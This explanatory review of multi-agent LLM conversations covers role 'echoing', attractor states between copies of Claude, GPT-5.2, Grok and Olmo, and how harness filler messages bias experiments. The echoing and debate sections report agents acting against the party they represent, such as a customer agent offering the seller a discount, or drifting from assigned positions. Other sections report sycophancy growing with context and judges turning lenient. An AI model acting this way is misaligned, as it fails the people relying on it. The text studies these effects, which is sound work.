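In long conversations, an agent can lose its assigned role altogether, and two agents with no task can end up sending each other almost the same message over and over. Some of this comes from the models, and some from harnesses that keep a conversation going after the agents have run out of things to say.

### Buyers that start to speak as sellers

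In one simulated car sale, a seller played by GPT-4o offered a Toyota for $35,500 and a backup camera for another $500. The buyer, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, replied as if it worked for the dealer, offering to include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The seller called this a great deal and began the paperwork.

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Echoing*. The paper counts an agent as echoing if it takes on its partner's language or aims, but not if it only agrees to a compromise. The researchers paired each of 22 customer agents, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, with each of three sellers. These 66 pairings produced over 2,500 conversations about hotel rooms, cars, industrial supplies and a medical check-up. Each agent had its own instructions, tools and version of the history, and a conversation ended when the agents made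 a deal or after each had taken about twelve turns.

GPT-4o then read every completed conversation and judged whether an agent had echoed, which one it was, and in which message it started.

| Model | Echoing in the three sales settings | Echoing in the medical setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2–10% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% on average | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% | 0% |
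| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% | 15–18% (both Gemini 2.5 models) |

The setting affected echoing almost as much as the model did. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that a doctor's clear authority helps both agents keep their roles, though Llama-3.1-8B did worse in the medical setting than in car sales.

The exact rates depend on the judge. On one sample of conversations, GPT-4o flagged 28% and GPT-4.1 flagged 46%. Human reviewers agreed with 91% of GPT-4o's verdicts but rejected about 13% of its flags, so the low rates for GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 may include a fair share of false alarms. The large differences between models are more reliable. Counting only completed deals would miss the problem, because 93% of all conversations ended successfully and the judge found the echoing among those.

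### Why the customer is more likely to echo

Customers echoed more often than sellers in all three sales settings. Shekkizhar and colleagues attribute this to training, in which models nearly always play the business and a person plays the customer. User simulators have the same problem. The comparison between customers and sellers isn't quite fair, because the researchers tested many models as customers but only three as sellers, which they chose partly for their low echoing rates.

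The customer's written reasoning partly supports the explanation. During one hotel booking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing the customer, wrote that "the user wants me to book a hotel room" and planned to report the details back to the user. The only party it could report to was the hotel. If the hotel's messages arrived under the user tag, as in the two-history loop, the model may have mistaken the hotel for the user it serves.

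The instructions may have added to the confusion. The shortest version told the model that it was "a customer agent" booking a room on behalf of a human. The model also had a tool for saving offers. When such an agent writes "I've saved that offer for you", it may be addressing its human client through the only channel it has. But this can't explain why one customer agent said it looked forward to welcoming the hotel to the Business Center Hotel.

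Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, and the conversations where it occurred lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so most of it started near the end, when the agents were confirming a deal. Shekkizhar and colleagues take the timing as a hint that instructions have less effect as a conversation grows. The stage of the sale could matter as much as the length of the conversation, because assistants constantly confirm bookings and ask whether there is anything else to help with. A long negotiation that never reaches a deal would help to separate the two explanations.

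### What reduces echoing

Raising reasoning effort from low to high made almost no difference. Customer models echoed in 32.7% of conversations at low effort and 32.9% at high effort, compared with 37.7% without reasoning. Clearer instructions helped a little, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in more than 60% of conversations with every version of the instructions, including the most explicit one, which told the customer that it was not responsible for the hotel's revenue.

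Changing the message format worked best. The researchers required each agent to write a short description of its role in one field and then its message in another, and the harness passed on only the message. Echoing fell to 9% with GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The researchers left out the Gemini models for technical reasons, so this figure isn't comparable with the averages above, which include the model that echoed most.

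Reminding agents of their role every few turns failed, in large part because the harness added the reminder to the end of the agent's own last message in the history. The model then treated the reminder as part of how it writes and sent a copy to its partner. Putting the reminder in a separate message would have been a fairer test. Egocentric context projection would probably help little here, since each agent already had its own history.

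### Two copies of Claude with nothing to do

Agents negotiating a sale have a reason to stay on the subject, but agents without a task can drift. For its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them almost no direction, with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the two soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or empty messages. The researcher who set up the experiments recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that practically every conversation followed the same course.

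In 200 of these conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared at least once in each and 96 times on average. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic named the pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor state is a topic or style that a model's open-ended conversations repeatedly settle into. Anthropic reported that this one emerged without any intentional training for it.

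Opus 4 drifted into the same state even when it had instructions. It did so within 50 turns in about 13% of the automated safety tests that gave it a specific task or role. One of these conversations began with plans for a criminal network and ended with fragments of Buddhist verse.

Anthropic repeated the experiment with several models for its 2026 Claude Mythos Preview system card, running 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The spiritual pattern had disappeared in all models from the 4.5 generation onward.

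| Model | Common topic | Common ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | Single emoji sent back and forth (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. This change is smaller than it looks, since Mythos Preview usually opened by asking its partner what the partner's experience was like. The style changed more clearly. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, Mythos Preview 37 and Opus 4.5 only 0.2.

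Each model's conversations lose direction. Some pairs invented a small project, such as writing a sonnet together, but dropped it within a few turns. Neither Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 nor the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists such conversations in its table of contents.

### Endpoints of other models

Other models besides Claude also have attractor states. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a catalogue published on LessWrong in February 2026, describes 30-turn conversations between copies of many models, with five different opening messages for each model. Copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design systems, refining numbered versions of a plan and repeatedly asking each other for details to tailor it. Grok moved toward a dense, excited style that the catalogue calls word salad.

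When the opening message told GPT-5.2 to talk about climbing, each copy offered to coach the other. They moved on to how climbing gyms grade their routes, and ended by sending each other the same two slogans, including "Grades are local." A system prompt that banned frameworks, protocols and versioning only delayed the usual result, and by turn 22 one copy was again offering its partner a menu of choices. Combining the ban with the climbing topic worked better, and three such conversations stayed on climbing, although the agents analysed slipping hands and feet with the same step-by-step precision that GPT-5.2 usually applies to systems.

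Telling one copy to play a human user didn't prevent the drift either. Two copies of Grok began with a bored office worker's question about spreadsheets and ended up writing in all capitals about fantasy football and video games. This fits the evidence on user simulators, since an assistant model in the user's role doesn't bring the conversation back to its purpose as a person would.

The catalogue also covers Olmo, an open model family with public versions from many stages of training. After 6,000 steps of fine-tuning on example conversations, all five pairs ended up alternating between the same offers of help, repeated word for word. After preference training, the conversations were more varied and included programming tutorials and fantasy stories. Early in reinforcement learning, the agents discussed physics and biology, but after 2,300 steps, four of five pairs exchanged short meditative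 phrases. Conversations between the released models did not all end the same way. Five conversations per stage are too few to attribute each change to the training that preceded it, but they suggest that later training can remove one attractor and create another.

### Models that pull others toward them

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, measured the endpoints of conversations rather than looking for patterns in a few striking transcripts. Two agents, one told to support a position and the other to oppose it, debated each of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. The agents were copies of one model in some debates and different models in others. The paper's summary gives the number of models as seven, but its methods section lists ten.

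The researchers embedded each message as 384 numbers, subtracted the average for each topic to remove what all its messages had in common, and then compared the final messages. They gave each model A a separation score,

S(A) = d²(A, B) / W(A),

where W(A) is the average squared distance of A's endpoints from their own centre, and d²(A, B) is the average squared distance from A's endpoints to those of B, the nearest other model. All eight models with a published score had one above 1, from 1.50 to 4.08, which Ko and Geiping read as proof that each has its own region.

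This score can't fall below 1, however, because the average squared distance between two sets of points is always

d²(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + D²,

where D is the distance between the two centres. If two models had equally scattered endpoints around the same centre, both would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. A score above 1 is therefore no evidence of separate regions.

The rest of the study provides better evidence. The models' average paths started close together and moved apart as the debates went on. Selected debates reached similar endpoints when repeated three times, and the models also separated when the agents were neutral discussants instead of opponents. The models thus seem to have their own endpoints on a wide range of topics. This analysis can't show whether the model matters more than the topic, because the subtraction removes most of the topic's effect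 beforehand.

When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than the endpoints they reached with copies of themselves. To see which of the two had moved, the researchers calculated the pull on model A,

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²,

where s_A and s_B are the endpoints of A and B with their own copies, and m is A's endpoint when it debates B. At α = 0 model A has not moved toward its partner, and at α = 1 it has gone all the way. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, with an average of 0.67, and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, with 0.27. Most models also moved sideways, by around 80% of the distance between the two original endpoints, so a mixed debate isn't simply a blend of two styles.

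Part of the pull may be an artefact of the formula. Chance variation in s_A affects both brackets, so a model that ignored its partner would still tend to score above 0, and a model with erratic endpoints would look easily influenced. But the influence also appears in the text. In a judge model's assessment, Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than other models did, and its partners began to do so too. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more flattering.

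Some agents also moved away from the position they were assigned to defend. GPT-based agents told to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it as the debate went on, according to a questionnaire they filled in after every turn. In debates between two copies of Nemotron, a small model from Nvidia, the judge rated agreement at 0.84 out of 1, compared with 0.12 for Grok, even though the Nemotron copies were assigned opposite positions.

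### How a slight preference compounds

The most common explanation for attractor states is feedback. Ko and Geiping cite a 2025 essay by the writer Scott Alexander for the idea that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's tendencies, so a small bias grows from turn to turn.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Let xₜ be the strength of a trait in message *t*, such as the amount of spiritual language on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that each reply matches the previous message to a degree *g* and adds a slight preference *b* of its own:

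xₜ₊₁ = *g* xₜ + *b*.

With *g* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.05, the trait has a strength of 0.05 in a reply to a neutral message, which few readers would notice. When two copies of the model talk to each other, it reaches 0.33 after ten messages and 0.48 after thirty. Whatever its initial strength, it levels off at *b*/(1 − *g*) = 0.5, ten times its strength in a reply to a neutral message. A person who keeps asking neutral questions prevents this buildup, because each reply then responds to a message without the trait.

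The same calculation may explain why some partners have more influence than others. If the second agent lacks this preference and matches its partner only to a degree of 0.5, the first model settles at about 0.09 instead of 0.5. The agent that copies less pulls the other toward itself, as Claude Haiku seems to do.

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2025) provides experimental support. Each agent in a chain received a text, rewrote or continued it according to its instructions, and passed the result to the next. Biases too small to matter in one text could accumulate along the chain, and the effect was stronger with open-ended instructions than with narrow tasks. This difference matches the contrast between free conversation and the climbing discussion with its long list of prohibitions. The agents didn't talk to each other, so the effect doesn't require a social relationship between them.

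Feedback doesn't necessarily make a trait more extreme. When the neutral discussants in Ko and Geiping's study talked to copies of themselves, their opinions settled at a stable level that differed between models. This is consistent with a process that levels off, but it is evidence against the idea that copies always push each other further in their initial direction. Feedback can explain how Claude Opus 4 went from a polite interest in consciousness to 2,725 spirals, but not where that interest, or any other initial preference, came from.

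### Rival explanations

Models without a task may do what they prefer. Anthropic hoped that open-ended conversations would reveal preferences that exist independently of human users, and Opus 4 described the transcripts as joyful when researchers showed them to it. But when the two copies could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. They had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they left before the emoji and the silence, which suggests that they weren't seeking that blissful late state. The early interest in consciousness is more plausible as a preference, although training on how to talk about itself could give a model the same habit. In its later card, Anthropic was unsure whether to regard such differences between models as personalities or as trained habits of style.

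The LessWrong catalogue proposes that long conversations between models are so unlike their training that the models go back to behaving like base models, which easily repeat themselves. Its own results fit this only partly. The Olmo version that repeated itself most had already been through thousands of steps of fine-tuning, and it repeated an assistant's offers of support. GPT-5.2's requests for more details to tailor a plan also look more like exaggerated assistant behavior than raw internet text.

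Other researchers have suggested that models gradually drift out of the assistant's character. Ko and Geiping cite work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' internal states along which this drift happens, particularly when the conversation turns to the model itself. This could help explain why two Claudes become mystical once they start discussing consciousness. It explains GPT-5.2 less well, since that model never seems to stop acting as an assistant.

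Exact repetition may have an even simpler explanation. A language model tends to continue patterns in its input, and each repetition strengthens the pattern. Ko and Geiping mention an experiment in which a single model repeatedly paraphrased its own output until it alternated between two versions. A loop of identical messages is therefore weak evidence about how two agents relate to each other. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos Preview's conversations mostly stayed coherent while repeating themselves.

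These explanations are compatible. Feedback describes how a tendency grows, and the tendency itself may come from preferences, training habits or copying. One way to test the feedback explanation is to replace the partner with a script that sends neutral replies of normal length. If feedback causes the drift, the trait should stay weak however long the conversation lasts. If the model drifts anyway, the length of its input would be a better explanation.

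### Why agents can't stop saying goodbye

Repeated farewells are the clearest example of behaviour that comes from the harness. Near the end of one conversation, a copy of Mythos Preview promised that if its partner sent another symbol, it would let that be the last word. The partner thanked it and said that this reply was the last message, but a turtle emoji followed.

Other models did much the same. In the catalogue, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 agreed that they had reached a natural end, then exchanged empty messages until one said that the silence had become another loop. Two copies of Olmo kept wishing each other calm harbours and kind tides, in slightly different words each time. A Claude playing a human user said that the laptop was closing.

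The harness calls each model again regardless of what the last message said. The model receives a goodbye as a new user message, which assistants learn to answer. Neither agent can refuse its turn, so the politest reply available is another goodbye. Opus 4's early exits suggest that giving agents a way to end the conversation would prevent many of these loops. Researchers who fix the length at 30 turns should therefore be cautious about interpreting what happens after both agents have tried to leave.

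### What the agents know at the start

The published opening messages may not be all that the agents received. In Anthropic's example from Opus 4, the first speaker remarks, before its partner has written anything, that it is interesting to be connected with another AI model. Mythos Preview also opened one conversation by noting that somebody had set up two AI models to talk. Neither could have learned this from an instruction to act freely, so the harness probably included it elsewhere in the input.

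An agent that has no task and knows its partner is an AI has an obvious subject to start with, so that knowledge could account for part of the interest in consciousness. It can't explain why conversations between Opus 4 agents and between Mythos Preview agents ended differently, or why GPT-5.2 preferred building systems to discussing its nature.

Readers raised the same problem with the LessWrong catalogue, which gives its system prompt as "You are a helpful assistant". One commenter, Wyatt Walls, noticed that the copies of Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to know immediately that both were AIs, and suspected that these runs had used a different system prompt, which was still in the published code but switched off. If so, some of the differences between Claude and the other models in the catalogue could come from the prompts rather than the models.

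Claude models can be slow to identify their conversation partner when the harness doesn't explain who it is. Walls reports that Sonnet and Haiku often do not accept that their partner is another Claude, and that even Opus 4.5 sometimes fails to recognise this. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, a blog post, describes a weekend experiment in which two linked Claudes either argued about which of them was the real one or worked out that they were in a harness and greeted the person running it. A direct test of whether an explanation helps would use the same model and opening message throughout, and tell only half of the pairs that their partner is an AI.

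## How filler messages change the behaviour observed

A harness that keeps giving agents turns when they have nothing to say often has to add filler messages. To find out whether filler changes an agent's behaviour, researchers have to compare runs with filler, runs without it, and runs with a real message in the same place.

### Where filler comes from

| Kind of filler | Typical text | Purpose |
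|---|---|---|
| Separator | "Next." | Keeps user and assistant messages alternating |
| Opening line | "Please begin." | Gives the first speaker something to answer |
| Continuation prompt | "Continue." | Keeps a rollout going after an agent has finished |
| Acknowledgement | "OK" | Fills the gap between two messages from the same speaker |
| Padding | Unrelated sentences | Makes conversations equally long |
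| Placebo | "There is no message this round." | Gives a control group something to read instead of a real message |

Most filler messages carry some meaning. Suppose the seller in the bicycle sale asks for $120, then sends a second message adding that the tyres are new. The harness inserts "OK" under the user tag between the two to keep the messages alternating. In the seller's history, the buyer now seems to have accepted the price. "Continue" can also read as a request for more of the same, even if the agent was about to change its position.

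Filler and the agent's reply to it also stay in the agent's history for the rest of the rollout. If the harness passes on the reply but not the filler, the partner gets an answer to a message it never received.

### Separating presence from content

A message can change an agent's behaviour through its content, or simply because there is a message at all. Three groups of rollouts, or arms, separate these effects. In one arm the agent receives no message, in another it receives filler, and in a third it receives the real message. If A₀, A_F and A_R are the agreement rates in these arms, then

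presence effect = A_F − A₀,

content effect = A_R − A_F,

and the two add up to the total effect, A_R − A₀.

In a hypothetical experiment, the seller lowers its price to $100 in 40% of rollouts when it answers again without a new message, in 48% after the message "Thanks for your answer", and in 60% after the buyer argues for $100. The presence effect is 8 points and the content effect is 12. A researcher who left out the filler arm would attribute all 20 points to the buyer's argument.

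The effects can also cancel out. If the seller had agreed in only 40% of rollouts after the real argument, a comparison without filler would show no effect, even though receiving any message raised agreement by 8 points and the argument's content lowered it by 8.

With 100 rollouts per arm, the margin of error on each difference is about 14 points, so chance could explain both effects in the example. A researcher would need about 600 rollouts per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point presence effect.

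The presence effect also depends on the filler. "Thanks for your answer" is polite and "Hmm" sounds doubtful, so they may have different effects. Using several fillers reduces the risk of mistaking the effect of one phrase for the effect of any message.

### A neutral message in front of a decision

Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, used all three arms to test whether a user's biased reasoning makes a model's own decisions more biased. Their 24,300 prompts covered nine biases, such as the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take).

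To measure a bias, they had the model make a numerical decision twice, once for a neutral version of a scenario and once for a version written to trigger the bias. The score is

m = k (|Δ₁| − |Δ₂|) / max(|Δ₁|, |Δ₂|),

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the distances of the two answers from reference values for the scenario, and k is 1 or −1, depending on which direction counts as biased. If the answers are 10 and 4 units from their reference values and k is 1, the score is 0.6. A score near 0 means that the wording made little difference.

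The model made these decisions with no earlier user message, after a neutral one, and after a biased one. The table shows the average absolute score.

| Model | No message | Presence effect | Content effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | +0.086 | −0.035 | +0.051 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.424 | +0.061 | −0.039 | +0.022 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.342 | +0.058 | −0.028 | +0.030 |
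| Phi-4 | 0.437 | +0.052 | −0.018 | +0.033 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.367 | +0.046 | −0.007 | +0.040 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | +0.025 | +0.009 | +0.034 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | +0.019 | −0.020 | 0.000 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | −0.101 | +0.037 | −0.064 |

The presence effects were statistically significant in every model, and the content effects were significant in all but Qwen and DeepSeek. In the six models with an overall increase, a neutral message alone accounted for most or all of it. In five of them, the biased message raised the score less than the neutral one did, but the paper's abstract attributes the increase to exposure to biased reasoning. Without the neutral-message arm, GPT-4o would have appeared almost unaffected, because its presence and content effects cancelled out almost exactly.

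A user message with a particular bias was no more likely to bring out that bias in the model than to bring out a different one. This also counts against the idea that models pick up a user's bias.

The presence effect includes more than the presence of a user message. With a neutral message, the model also wrote an acknowledgement before deciding and received the scenario in several messages instead of one. The neutral message was specific to the scenario, so it may have contained something relevant to the decision.

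Ignoring the sign of the score also means that some of the reported increase could come from more erratic decisions instead of more biased ones. For example, if two scenarios each score 0.1 without a message and then +0.5 and −0.3 with one, the average bias is still 0.1, but its average size rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The results are also limited to eight models from 2024.

### Unrelated conversations and agreeable advice

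The best evidence on filler and agreement comes from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 38 students used a chatbot for two weeks, producing histories that averaged about 34,000 tokens. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

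Each model gave advice with no history, with a student's real history, and with an equally long history of conversations unrelated to the student. ChatGPT had generated the unrelated conversations, which dealt with facts and writing tasks. The table shows the three models for which the researchers report an increase with unrelated history.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without history | Change with unrelated history | Change with real history |
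|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 points | +4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 points | +12 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 points | +25 points |

For GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, an unrelated history had about the same effect as the student's own. Subtracting one column from the other gives content effects of −1, 3 and 10 points, which are rough because the estimates come from separate regressions. The figures for Llama 4 Scout are the least reliable because the researchers excluded its gibberish responses, which it produced with 55% of the unrelated histories and 38% of the real ones. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1 changed little even with the real histories.

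An unrelated history adds length, but it also contains repeated examples of an assistant doing what a user wants. The models may have continued this pattern. A history of the same length in which the assistant often disagrees with the user would test that explanation. This matters for rollouts because an agent late in a long conversation has many of its own cooperative replies in its history. It might then agree more readily than at the start, even if its partner's arguments haven't improved.

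### Fifty judgements or fifty trivia questions

*AMEL* (accumulated message effects on LLM judgements; Temkit, 2026) studies what happens when a model makes many judgements in one conversation. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for release, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier judgements. The earlier answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split.

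An evenly split history still changed the verdicts. To find out whether this came from the earlier judgements or from having any history at all, Temkit replaced 50 balanced judgements with 50 trivia questions and their answers. The test covered two small models and 21 pieces of code. The table shows the change in the share of "no" answers, in percentage points.

| Model | Trivia compared with no history | Judgements compared with trivia | Judgements compared with no history |
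|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | −5 | −25 | −30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −18 | −27 | −45 |

The trivia column shows the presence effect, and the middle column shows the content effect. For GPT-4.1 Nano, the presence effect could be due to chance. In Temkit's text, the effect of judgements on this model is about four times that of trivia, but the published figures of 0.30 and 0.05 give a ratio of six, and rounding can't explain the difference. The ratio of 2.5 for Llama is correct.

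The direction of the effect is a bigger problem. Temkit describes it as a shift toward "no", but the formula subtracts the share of "no" answers without history from the share with it, so a negative score means fewer "no" answers. A separate test of the models' probabilities supports this second reading. GPT-4.1 Nano gave "Yes" a probability of 0.13 without history, and that probability was higher after every history in the test, even those that were mostly "no". Llama behaved the same way.

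The same problem affects the paper's main conclusion, that models conform to their earlier verdicts. Across all models, scores averaged −0.113 for mostly negative histories and +0.053 for mostly positive ones. The formula for positive histories counts "yes" answers, so both figures mean more "yes" answers. If Temkit's analysis followed the formula, a long series of judgements made the models more willing to say "yes" whatever the earlier verdicts were. An agent that reviews many pieces of work in one rollout could become more lenient for the same reason.

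Five earlier judgements had about the same effect as fifty, so shortening a history may not remove the problem. Temkit didn't test fewer than five. In the probability test, however, Llama continued to shift as the number of judgements rose from five to fifty.

Temkit also concludes that the position of earlier judgements doesn't matter. It placed five mostly negative judgements at the start, at the end or throughout a conversation with 45 balanced ones, and the average score stayed between −0.36 and −0.39. But the same two models scored −0.30 and −0.45 with 50 balanced judgements alone, an average of about −0.38. The five negative judgements may have had no effect, in which case moving them couldn't have made a difference.

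### "Um", "OK" and "Hmm" during a task

Very short fillers can affect performance too. To test the robustness of *MT-OSC*, a method of condensing conversation histories, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) added one or two user messages to conversations in which a user reveals a task bit by bit. The added messages were filler words such as "Um", "OK" and "Hmm", repetitions of earlier messages, or on-topic but useless remarks.

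Across six models and four kinds of task, including mathematics and programming, filler and repetition lowered performance by 2.5–3 points, while useless remarks lowered it by 7.9. The presence of an extra message therefore accounts for about 3 points of the drop, and its content for about 5. However, the remarks could be several sentences long and the fillers could be a single word, so the 5 points also include the effect of a longer message.

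The scoring may understate how much filler harms performance, because a task counted as solved if any reply in the conversation was correct, and every added message gave the model another attempt.

Singh and colleagues measured task performance, which is weak evidence about agreement. An agent that loses track of a problem could accept its partner's mistake or fail to follow its partner's correct argument.

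### Padding to a fixed length

The filler has to be about as long as the real message, so that an effect of length isn't mistaken for an effect of content. Researchers have tried several kinds of filler, and they aren't interchangeable.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes a test in which researchers masked the padding so that the model could not read it, but left a gap of the same length in the input. With 30,000 masked tokens, performance fell by at least 7.9% in both models, which suggested that length harms performance even without distracting text.

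*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes that interpretation. In a retrieval test with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, performance fell by 46 points when the researchers masked the filler but did not fall when they left it visible. Masking creates a problem of its own because models never encounter such long gaps in training.

Blank space can also lower performance. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of whitespace. Ordinary sentences seem to do the least damage. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) reports broadly similar success rates when padding such as "The sky is blue" more than doubled the length of each item.

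These tests measured accuracy, but filler that leaves accuracy unchanged may still affect agreement. Jain and colleagues used unrelated conversations about as long as the harmless filler in the retrieval test, and three models became more agreeable. This is only weak evidence, because the models and texts differed.

### Why "Wait" isn't neutral

Some words that look like filler work as instructions. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 open models without reasoning training the same error in two places, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Models corrected the user's error far more often. Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

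blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message).

On school mathematics, the models reached the right answer 18.3% of the time when the error was in their own reply and 88.1% of the time when it was in the user's message. The blind spot calculated from these averages is 1 − 0.183/0.881, or 79%. Adding "Wait" after the model's own error raised accuracy to 79.6%, which reduces the blind spot to about 10%. Averaged over all models and tests, "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

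| Word added after the model's own error | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Errors from real model solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |

All three words signal a change of direction, so the experiment included no filler word. In Tsui's example, the model ends its reply immediately after the error, and any added word would make it continue. The improvement could therefore come from continuing or from the meaning of "Wait". Adding a word such as "So" would show how much each contributes.

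Tsui suspects that "Wait" helps models correct their own errors because they have learned from text in which such words come before a second look. It doesn't seem to work by making the model treat its own error as the user's. The models' internal states differed consistently between errors in their own replies and errors in user messages, and shifting the states toward the pattern for user errors made the models correct themselves more often. "Wait" hardly moved the states in that direction.

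The effect of "Wait" also depends on where it appears. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, adding it to a user message that repeated the error made almost no difference.

The gain would probably be much smaller for mistakes that models make on their own. When Tsui presented such mistakes as the user's, three small models corrected only 4–11% of them. Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot, so "Wait" should also make less difference to most current models. A harness that adds "Wait" to an agent's message could still trigger a change of mind that the partner appears to have caused.

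### Histories without a user message

A harness that stores several messages under one tag can produce a history in which the assistant seems to have been talking to itself. Østerbye tested such histories in *The Turn-Taking Assumption* with a simple sum, in which "aaa" is 2, "bbb" is 3 and the model has to work out "aaa + bbb". The test was exploratory and covered 28 models from seven providers, with seven runs each. Language models wrote most of the paper's text.

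| History | Correct answers out of 196 |
|---|---|
| Three user messages, with "OK" from the assistant between them | 188 |
| Three user messages in a row | 177 |
| Three assistant messages | 0 |
| Three assistant messages, then "?" from the user | 182 |

The acknowledgements made practically no difference. Nine of the runs without them returned an error instead of an answer. Of the rest, 95% were correct, compared with 96% of the runs in which the assistant had replied "OK".

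The jump from 0 to 93% after a single question mark may be an artefact of the harness. All the failed runs returned an exact copy of the last assistant message. One model returned only errors when the history contained three user messages in a row or ended in "?", but no errors when it contained only assistant messages. The harness may therefore have returned the stored message without calling the models. The 196 runs also include seven nearly identical repetitions per model, so they amount to far fewer than 196 independent tests.

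Even if the failure is real, the filler was a question mark, which implies a question. Replacing it with a full stop would show whether the models needed a question or just a user message. No other study of filler tested assistant-only histories, so the result needs independent replication, with logs of what each provider received. Until then, ending every history with a user message is an easy precaution.

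### Crossing role tag, speaking order and filler

None of these studies tested whether short filler messages, such as "Please begin" or "Continue", change how often two agents in a conversation agree. Bertalanič and Fortuna came closest when they showed debating agents unrelated reasoning, but they measured accuracy rather than agreement.

Changing the tag can also require filler, which complicates a direct test. If the harness moves a partner's message from the user tag to the assistant tag, the agent's history ends with an assistant message, so it needs another user message before the agent can answer. A researcher who adds this message only in that condition changes both the tag and the filler. Using the same harness lines in every condition avoids this problem.

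Suppose the seller has to estimate what its bicycle is worth, and the buyer's message arrives after the seller's first estimate. Both columns contain the same words in the same order, and the harness joins consecutive user messages.

| Part of the seller's history | Buyer's words as user | Buyer's words as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Request to estimate the value | user | user |
| The seller's first estimate, $120 | assistant | assistant |
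| "Continue." | user | user |
| The buyer's message | user | assistant |
| "State your estimate." | user | user |

The researcher changes the speaking order by leaving out the seller's first estimate, so that the seller reads the buyer's message before giving any estimate. The buyer's message is either missing, filler ("I have read everything so far") or real ("The worn brakes bring it down to $100"). The tag can vary only when there is a message, so there are ten conditions: two without a message, four with filler and four with a real message. The outcome is the share of runs in which the seller's final estimate is $100.

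| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| No message and filler, in the same order | Presence of a message from the partner |
| Filler and real message, with the same tag and order | Content of the message |
| User tag and assistant tag, with the same words and order | Role tag |
| Message before and after the first estimate, with the same words and tag | Speaking order, including any effect of having already answered |
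| Identical runs | Chance variation |

The filler arm is also needed to interpret the effect of the tag. In another invented example, the seller ends at $100 in 60% of runs after a real message under the user tag and in 50% under the assistant tag, a difference of 10 percentage points. With filler, the rates are 48% and 46%, so 2 of those points appear even when the message has no argument. Compared with filler, the real message raises the rate by 12 points under the user tag and 4 under the assistant tag, so the tag changes the effect of the buyer's argument by 8 points.

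Since "Continue" and "State your estimate" appear in every condition, comparing the conditions can't show what effect these lines have. The researcher can remove or reword the lines under the user tag in a few extra runs. Repeating runs without any changes also matters, because a model can change its answer even when the prompt stays the same, as in Satla and Nagaraj's relabelling experiment.

This design tests only one exchange. In a long rollout, filler may recur many times and the agents read each other's replies to it, so its effect could grow or wear off. To find out, the researcher can continue the conversation for another ten or twenty turns under each filler rule. Each rollout should then count as one observation, however many messages it contains, because every message depends on the ones before it.

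### What to disclose about filler

Readers can judge the influence of filler only if they know what each agent received. A report of simulated conversations should disclose:

- the exact text, tag and position of every line the harness added, and which agents saw it;
- how many filler messages a typical rollout contained, how long they were, and whether the agents' replies to them stayed in the histories;
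- the complete input for at least one turn of each agent, after the template had added its own text and joined or rejected messages;
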